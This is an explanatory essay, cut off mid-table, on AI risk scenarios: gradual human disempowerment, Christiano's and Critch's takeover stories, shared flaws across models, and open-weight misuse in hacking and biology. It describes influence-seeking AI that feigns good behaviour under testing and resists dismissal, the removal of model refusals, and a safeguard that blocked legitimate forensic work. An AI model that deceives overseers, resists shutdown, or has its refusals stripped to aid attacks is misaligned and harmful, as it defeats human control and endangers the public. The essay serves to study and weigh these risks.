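Culture here includes beliefs, customs, stories and art. Ideas have depended on people to believe them and pass them on, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, choose and circulate much of what people read. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models.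 A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though neither company had intended the persona to spread.

States have depended on taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make governments more inclusive, because a state that needs skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. Automated forces and taxes on AI companies would end this dependence, even if officials adopted AI only to save money, reduce corruption or keep up with a neighbouring country. AI could also detect protests before they grow and draft laws so complicated that citizens need AI to understand them. Officials can buy these systems from any capable developer or download them.

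#### Why the three may not correct each other

Using the state to fix problems in the economy or culture can give it more power over citizens. If wages disappear, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. This would solve the economic problem but leave citizens relying on the government's goodwill. Similarly, letting the state police AI-made propaganda gives officials more control over what citizens hear. Companies can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to sway legislation and public opinion, and AI companies have the same motive to resist rules that would reduce their sales.

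AI could cause relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than ever but decide less and less. It could also cause absolute disempowerment, in which people can't even secure necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

This argument stays essentially the same if another developer takes the lead, the lead shrinks, or the number of developers grows. It depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at almost everything, including making decisions. If AI progress stops well short of that, employers and governments will still need people, and people will keep the influence that comes from being needed.

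### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano had described a similar decline six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue each kind of goal. Police forces told to reduce complaints might suppress them, and companies told to raise profits might manipulate their customers.

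People would notice and correct some of this at first. As the systems became more complicated, the corrections would need AI, which would also work towards something measurable. Christiano thought some states might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong.

The second half of the essay is about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. Developers train a model by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would also score well, because good work would bring it more influence. Testing for good behaviour might favour systems that are good at appearing well behaved. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but by his reasoning even the second-best or tenth-best developer could produce one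 once its models understood the world well enough.

AI systems that seek influence would do useful work at first, because any that misbehaved alone would be shut down. The danger comes when people depend on AI so much that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Such a system might then gain more from a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off the first failures, and others would follow. No system would need to be ahead of the rest, because together they would already run the police, the factories and the banks.

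In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Christiano compared this to hiring 100 billion employees who are collectively far more powerful than everybody else. Their employers couldn't easily dismiss them, because nobody else could do the work and the employees could block their own dismissal.

Christiano's scenario assumes that many organisations are using AI by then. If progress were very fast, he expected the same basic problems to appear inside a single laboratory instead. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each. In his view, a crowded market therefore increases the risk somewhat, but he thought some risk would remain even if almost any one of the factors he listed were removed.

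### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. The main one goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a new planning algorithm, and competing companies use it to sell software that helps managers.
2. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
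3. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading mostly with one another. Robot manufacturers join them, and together they no longer need anything from outside. This is the "production web".
4. The companies replace nearly all their workers, with generous retirement packages, and sell people goods at very low prices. Banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail.
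5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Courts can't help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and the consumers are getting cheap goods.
6. People finally agree that something is wrong, but by then they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are well defended. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

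Critch then changes the details of the story, but it ends the same way each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Countries with looser rules attract more of the companies and grow rich, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose importance.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead, and someone who wanders off will usually rejoin the others. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group. Likewise, shutting down one AI company would leave its customers under the same pressure to automate, and they would buy from another.

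Competition alone doesn't explain the last step of the story, because the companies' owners need oxygen too. If each company's AI served its owners, it would warn them that they were all heading for disaster, and they would have every reason to agree to stop. Critch's explanation is that the companies' real objectives lie in opaque networks of parameters, which developers had tuned for productive business in the early days. So the story needs both AI whose goals differ slightly from its owners' goals and competition, which explains why the owners keep using systems they can't check.

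The effect of competition also depends on how much of a disadvantage a company takes on by looking after people. Suppose that some companies reinvest all their profits, while another reinvests 90% and spends the rest on human needs. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the first group grows 100-fold while the other company grows 63-fold. That company falls behind slowly, and a modest tax on all of them would remove the difference. Human oversight may be a far greater disadvantage. If a manager takes a day to approve a deal that a rival's AI can close in a minute, the company loses the deal. Competitive pressure is therefore a greater threat to people's control over businesses than to their share of the proceeds, at least while somebody can enforce that share.

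### When a sudden takeover needs a lead

Defenders could use rival AI against a single misaligned system that tried to take over, just as they could against a human plotter. To win alone, the system would have to be far more capable than anything the defenders had.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length in late 2008 whether one system could get that far ahead, mainly on the blog Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that they argued the same themes in person in June 2011. "Foom" is their word for a very fast takeoff. In Yudkowsky's scenario, as Haggstrom (2013) summarises it, an AI that is better than people at building AI improves so quickly that within perhaps weeks or even hours it can take over the world.

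Hanson expected progress to be spread across the economy. An economist writing for Econlib agreed, predicting that superintelligence, if it came at all, would arrive gradually and in many places, with no dramatic advantage for whoever was first. One reader of *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky's post about a world under a single dominant power, thought Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing different periods. Hanson doubted that one group would dominate once people could run human minds on computers, while Yudkowsky expected either one dominant group or a high chance of total war after AI far surpassed human intelligence. If many years separate these two developments, both could be right.

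The main question is whether improvements stay with the project that makes them. Growth will be local if an AI improves mainly through its own discoveries and can keep them secret, but the gains will spread if it needs other people's chips, tools and ideas and those people can learn from its successes. The record so far fits Hanson's view better, since the leading American developers are a few weeks apart and open-weight models follow within months. But people have directed most of the research until now, so the record is weak evidence about what would happen at a company whose AI has taken over that work.

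Even if Hanson is right, people could lose control, because the production web depends on the kind of widespread growth he expected. Growth can also be fast and widespread at the same time. In Critch's quickest story, developers use free bargaining software to create dozens of automated organisations within 60 days. By day 150, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, three of them start covering the Earth with factories and agree to divide the planet among themselves, although one is expanding faster than the other two.

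A misaligned system acting alone needs a large lead over other systems only if those systems are reliable and somebody is using them for defence. If several of them share hidden goals, or fail in the same crisis, the misaligned system faces much weaker opposition. It might also already control something vital, such as an army's robots or a power grid. In these cases it could do enormous damage without being the most capable AI.

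### Many companies, one flaw

A market with many AI products can still depend on only a few models. Cursor, for example, built its programming model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and many other companies can build products on the same base. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call it a "monoculture" when one or a few models become so dominant that their subtle flaws appear everywhere. They separately warn of cascading failures, in which AI agents in connected systems such as financial markets trigger one another's mistakes.

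Suppose a bank has three AI systems check each large payment, and each misses one fraud in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fraud about one time in a million. If they come from the same base model and have the same blind spot, all three may miss nearly one fraud in 100, so the second and third checks would add little protection.

Such failures are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* points out that one unusual case or malicious instruction can make every agent fail at once, all giving the same wrong answer with high confidence. To the person supervising them, this looks like agreement. Having one language model judge another's work is a common precaution, but it fails too if the judge shares the flaw.

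Companies may all build on a second-rate model because it is cheap, and they would then share its flaws just as they would share those of the best model. If they later switch together to another model, they exchange one set of shared flaws for another. More developers would help, but only if they trained their models separately and customers were spread among them. Even separately trained models can share flaws if they learn from the same internet text, as the Sydney episode suggests, or are distilled from the same rival's model. Publishing a model's weights can also leave thousands of copies with a flaw that the developer cannot fix.

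A shared flaw by itself is more likely to cause a severe outage than a permanent loss of control, because people can switch the systems off and repair them. It becomes much more dangerous in the world Christiano described, where nobody can run hospitals, banks or police forces without AI during repairs.

### Would people let it happen?

The gradual scenarios require billions of people to lose their influence without stopping the process. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, considers this their main weakness. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which losing influence leads to losing more of it, but almost nothing that would counteract the loss. They mention revolt mainly to suggest that AI would help the state prevent it.

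Jedlička cites past and present resistance to technology. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to poison training data, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds, because their laws and institutions differ. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of powerful AI cause enough political upheaval to redirect the technology, perhaps before it arrives. Political reactions to a prediction of disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it.

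This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or the same everywhere, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before any upheaval. Timing seems decisive, because strikes and mutinies work while employers still need the strikers and armies still need soldiers. People have this leverage early on, when the harm may not yet be obvious enough to make them protest.

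Owners, voters and regulators might also stop the loss of control without an upheaval. Shareholders can replace a board, and governments can tax AI companies or require a person to approve important decisions. These powers exist today, so losing control is not inevitable, but they may weaken as AI takes on more work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Christiano imagined investors whose shares kept rising in value while the advisers they relied on misled them about what their money was achieving. Rules that keep people in charge also cost money, which gives companies a reason to evade them and countries a reason to offer looser rules than their rivals.

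An international agreement could remove much of that temptation, and it would be easier to reach if only a few governments and companies had to sign. The structure of the industry can therefore affect how hard the danger is to reduce, even when it doesn't contribute to the danger.

A more optimistic reply is that competition rewards obedient AI. Customers don't want a bookkeeping system that steals, and they will leave a developer whose models ignore instructions for one whose models follow them. Competition therefore gives every developer, leading or not, a reason to fix the failures that customers can see. It gives much less protection against failures hidden from customers, including those of the systems Christiano describes, which behave well in order to gain influence.

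Obedient AI would also address some of the arguments better than others. If AI reliably did what its owners really wanted, the production web would probably not use up the oxygen. The bakery's bookkeeper would still lose her job, because the owner wants cheaper bookkeeping and the AI provides it. Kulveit and colleagues list loyal AI representatives for ordinary people as a possible remedy. They could warn people early and bargain for them, provided that people who no longer earn wages could still afford good ones.

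### What would count as evidence

Neither growing prosperity nor rising wages would refute the gradual argument. The process it describes begins with growth and cheap goods, and in a model that Kulveit and colleagues adapted from economists' simulations, wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. The argument is hard to test because it fits both good and bad news, so they propose measuring people's influence as well as their income. Their measures include the share of major company decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends unsupervised, and how well elections and other democratic procedures still change policy.

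| What to watch | For the thesis | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | Falls far below 60% as AI spreads | Stays near 60% although AI does much of the work |
| Oversight in companies | Companies drop human approval because it is too slow | Companies that keep it hold their market share |
| Governments | Those that rely less on taxing wages become less responsive to voters | Voters still change policy as easily as before |
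| Reversals | Attempts to take work back from AI fail because the cost is too high | An industry or state takes work back and keeps up with its rivals |

Workers' share of income is the easiest indicator to measure, but a fall in it is ambiguous. If it falls because a few shareholders are getting richer, people still control the money, and the problem is inequality. The thesis is true only if control passes to AI systems or to institutions that nobody can redirect.

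The most direct test of whether competition has taken control away from people is whether firms can stop using AI for a task and survive. A large bank that can return its lending decisions to human staff after a scandal and remain in business still has a choice. But if every bank that tries this loses its customers within a year, the pressure is as strong as Critch feared, no matter how many developers sell the software.

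## What harm can small groups do with models anyone can download?

A single person or small group can misuse AI to do great harm if they want to and have the means. Publishing the weights of a capable model may give them the means, whichever company trained it. Misuse requires this intent, whereas people could lose control gradually even if nobody wanted that to happen.

### When destruction is cheap

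Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, for useful inventions, and some have been grey, for harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than good policy.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the bomb. He imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists in other countries would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people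 would hide some. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, the police can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual". By devastation he means at least 15% of the world's people dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is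 false.

The danger grows with the number of people who are able to cause mass destruction. Suppose one person in ten million would try to destroy a city in a given year if they could. If only 1,000 specialists know how, we should expect one attempt every 10,000 years, but if a billion people know how, we should expect 100 attempts a year.

A weapon that is harder to make can still destroy civilisation if a single use does enough damage. Bostrom asks what would happen if five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a germ that kills billions after one release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda have tried to get both nuclear and biological weapons.

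Whether open-weight models could have this effect depends partly on what attackers lack. In Bostrom's story, glass and batteries were easy to get, so people needed only the idea. AI can supply ideas and instructions, and in hacking it can do the work itself, but it can't supply materials such as plutonium. Attackers must also get the model to help them, and they must do their damage before defenders can respond.

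Small groups could do this harm if even one developer published the weights of a capable enough model, no matter who leads in AI, how far ahead the leader is or how many developers there are. A large lead could even delay the danger if the leader kept its weights private, because nobody else would have such a model to publish.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that runs its own model can see what customers ask it to do. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Nobody can detect and stop misuse this way when people run a model on their own machines.

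Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can alter a model so that it stops refusing. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version altered this way. Searching for the usual term for these versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 results. The alteration doesn't have to make the model much worse at other things. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still performed most normal tasks after Anthropic weakened its refusals.

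Many users don't need to alter the model. SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 a set of hacking tasks and a set of biology tasks that could be used for good or harm. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. The American centre asked the model for help with 30 openly malicious or unauthorised hacking activities, and it refused most of them. But it refused none of ten technical tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws. This agrees with SaferAI's result if GLM-5.2's refusals depend mainly on whether a request sounds malicious. The model also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than American models did,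 and in more detail, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were right. CAISI warned that its tests measured only what people could get by asking, so they understate how easy misuse is for someone who removes the refusals.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to make xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answer almost any request. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a weakness for every user at once, while people who have downloaded an open model can keep using the old version.

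### Evidence from hacking

Downloadable models have recently become much better at attacking software. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the same 41 Chrome flaws as Kimi K3 and scored how far it got towards full control. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own test on Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

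Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 in more realistic conditions by asking it to exploit Firefox's patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix during that time, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from it to the flaw.

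The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the public record of changes to the code. They told it to look for fixes that users had not yet received, and gave it no more help. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones concerned security. The goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could steal saved passwords this way.

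GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Firefox has about 200 million users. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000, according to iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Each time, the model also found the same unpublished flaw, which let the attack escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after the researchers had reported it. The same approach failed against Chrome even after the researchers had spent about $100,000, so how well a company protects its software still makes a large difference.

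Earlier in the year, Anthropic ran a similar experiment in which Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The two experiments differ too much for their results to rank the models, but together they show how quickly this kind of work spread from a restricted model to one anyone can download.

These attacks also cost very little. Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, combine a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, Kumari reports. Both flaws were already known, so such an attack would work mainly against people who had not updated their software. But the low cost is evidence against Tse and colleagues' expectation that well-resourced actors would be the main danger at the frontier. Large models need expensive hardware,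 but an attacker can rent it for a day or two.

Results on simulated networks are less impressive. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test on finding flaws in open-source programs, code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on familiar code may therefore overstate how well a model finds new flaws. The Firefox experiment largely avoids this problem, because most of the fixes were too recent to be in the model's training data.

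There is less evidence from real attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack suggests that people are automating their hacking, but it does not show that publishing weights made it possible, because open-source agent software can also run closed models. A government could also have been behind the attack, and governments have other ways to hack.

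By Bostrom's measure, these attacks are easy but each does limited harm. Stealing passwords from many Firefox users would be a serious crime, but it would fall far short of his threshold for devastating a civilisation, which is harm as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. To reach that threshold, hackers would have to disable services such as power and water in many places and keep them disabled while engineers worked to restore them.

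### Evidence from biology

A biological attack could do far more damage, but it requires laboratory work as well as knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with that work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

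Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, which are the central steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and made them choose materials from a list that included useless ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Even if twice as many people had finished in the AI group as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

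Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the group with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without it, and people with AI got further on nearly every intermediate step. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

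The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Both the group with AI and the group without it named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end of the trial, the people with AI considered it less helpful than they had in week two, while the people without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial tested novices working alone, so it is weak evidence about what a trained biologist or a team like the one Bostrom imagined could do. It also used models from mid-2025. Because open-weight models lag by only a short time, the best of them had overtaken the tested models by the second half of 2026, at least in general ability.

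Developers have grown more worried about their own models, though mostly as a precaution. In 2025 Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make such weapons, and OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that the tests would provide warning of a sudden jump.

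These judgements are about closed models, which have filters and monitoring. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. If an open model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, anyone could use it without filters or monitoring.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Defenders can download the same models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI to help it investigate by taking apart the code used in the attack. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. Access to a closed model with fewer restrictions would also have solved the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI offer such access to organisations they have vetted, but a company under attack may not have time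 to apply.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than their victims. He told TechCrunch that a gang that locks up a hospital's files for ransom can change its tactics in a week, but the hospital can't adapt that quickly.

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, sided with Delangue in an open letter, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix flaws. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison 2026). Holley reasons that an attacker used to be able to spend months looking for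 a single bug that nobody else would find. If machines can find all such bugs with little effort, defenders can fix them first, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* explains.

Six months later, GLM-5.3 broke every version of Firefox that Epoch tried. Holley could still be right in the long run, because a program has a limited number of flaws and each fix removes one. But when Mozilla publishes a fix before delivering it to users, it also gives attackers a clue about the flaw. Finding flaws faster can therefore put users at greater risk until updates reach them faster too. Epoch recommends shortening the delay between publishing and delivering fixes, and not publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

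One clear advantage of closed models is that their developers can give defenders access first. This matters because hospitals and small businesses often take much longer than browser users to install updates. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 appeared by limiting Mythos Preview to a selected group, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The head start helped only people who installed the fixes in that time.

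Defence is harder in biology than in software. In a July statement answering the companies' letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that capable models could quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, had to test vaccines on people, manufacture them and deliver them across the country.

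Despite Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models, Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also treats the advantage to attackers as a worry that testing models before release should settle. The trial by Hong and colleagues addresses only part of that worry. Attackers also have to do slow, difficult laboratory work, which the models of mid-2025 did little to speed up. If later models make that work much easier, the attackers' advantage will be as large as Amodei fears, because vaccines will not have become comparably easier to deliver.

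### Would small disasters come first?

Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is less worried about misuse. Alexander estimates that closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, so the public learns what a dangerous capability looks like before everybody has it. He also expects the harm to begin small. Politicians dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If criminals used open models to cause billions of dollars of damage by hacking, he thinks governments would act long before the internet collapsed.

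The same reasoning applies to biological attacks. Alexander notes that the median attack on Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-government attackers killed no one. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person, which limits their damage. AI would make these attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. An early AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and governments would then panic and ban open weights.

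Alexander admits a weakness in this argument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI is still only slightly helpful. Suppose people attempt such attacks once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their deadliness to multiplying it a thousandfold. If the attempts come at random, the chance of none in that year is 61%. But Alexander argues that AI would probably make attempts more common as well as more deadly. With two attempts a year on average, the chance of a year with no attempt to serve as a warning would fall to 14%, which is still high when the next attack could kill millions.

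Alexander also thinks hacking alone would be enough to alarm governments. Perhaps it would, but they might respond with rules that cover hacking and not biology.

A small attack is also less useful as a warning once the weights are public. Suppose a published model helps somebody kill two people. A ban would not remove that model from anyone's computer, but it could stop developers from publishing the next, more dangerous one. This works only if every country where developers might publish such a model reacts in the same way, and an attack in Europe might not persuade China to stop its companies from publishing weights. If the same model could also help a more skilled group carry out a large attack, the warning comes too late. Alexander's argument is therefore strongest for hacking, where attacks happen every day and most of the damage can be repaired.

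### Safeguards that outlast the release

Since users can remove a model's refusals, some researchers have tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed certain texts about biology from a model's training data. A program flagged any document that contained at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In one version, the researchers deleted every flagged document. In another, for the last stage of training, a small AI model trained on examples labelled by experts read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

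The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology in question. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtering was far harder to undo than other kinds of protection, which people can usually remove within a few hundred steps.

This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive release, but it has limits. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, and the researchers measured their knowledge with questions about harmless topics related to weapons. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the models' original training text, so a determined group with more money could retrain them on more. A filtered model could also use the missing knowledge if somebody supplied it, for example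 through a search engine. None of the defences the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering training data may work less well for hacking. Moonshot left out material about cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above its predecessor's 33%. The model probably stayed good at hacking because hacking is closely related to programming, which Moonshot wanted it to do well. A developer can remove facts about viruses and lose few customers, but removing a model's understanding of how programs go wrong also makes it worse at fixing them. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3 as having "emergent cyber capabilities", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*,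 although Axios reports that the company had also trained it specifically to find flaws.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary barrier with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. A delay lets defenders find and fix some flaws first, but two weeks is very little time to update a hospital's computers. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after releasing them. The delay did not protect Firefox, because the first version of the browser that Epoch's researchers broke came out in September.

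Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested what a malicious user might do with them by training them to carry out harmful tasks and measuring how dangerous they became. It concluded that they did not add substantially to the danger from models already available, and published them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that people soon made hundreds of versions that no longer refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's test had allowed for that, but they object that the company set its own standard, without outside oversight, and compared its models with a level of risk that keeps rising. Within weeks of OpenAI's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

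Some companies offer separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of an open model. One of these, Mistral's Shieldstral, screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A business can use it to stop its customers from misusing a model, but an attacker running the same model at home will not install it.

The most durable safeguards may lie outside the models. Somebody who wants to make a virus still needs DNA, and Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of DNA orders. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA for everyone, rather than letting people buy their own synthesis machines. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a textbook, a closed model or a downloaded one. Hackers don't need to order anything comparable, so protection against them depends on companies fixing software,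 and users updating it, faster than a rented model can attack it.

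## Does having more developers raise or lower the risk?

Each additional developer seems to add risk, because any one of them could make a dangerous model available to everyone by publishing its weights, or could cause an accident, such as losing control of a system it has trained. But more developers can also expose one another's failures, supply AI to people defending against attacks, and discover better ways of making AI safe. The total risk therefore depends on both the number of developers and how that number affects each one's behavior.

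### Counting the chances

Suppose that each of n developers has a probability p of causing a disaster over some period, and that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Each developer avoids disaster with probability 1 − p, so all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one disaster is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer has a 1% chance of a failure, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is about 5% with five developers and 39% with fifty. These figures change a great deal if the failures are linked, or if each developer's chance of failure depends on the number of developers.

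| Assumption | Five developers | Fifty developers |
|---|---|---|
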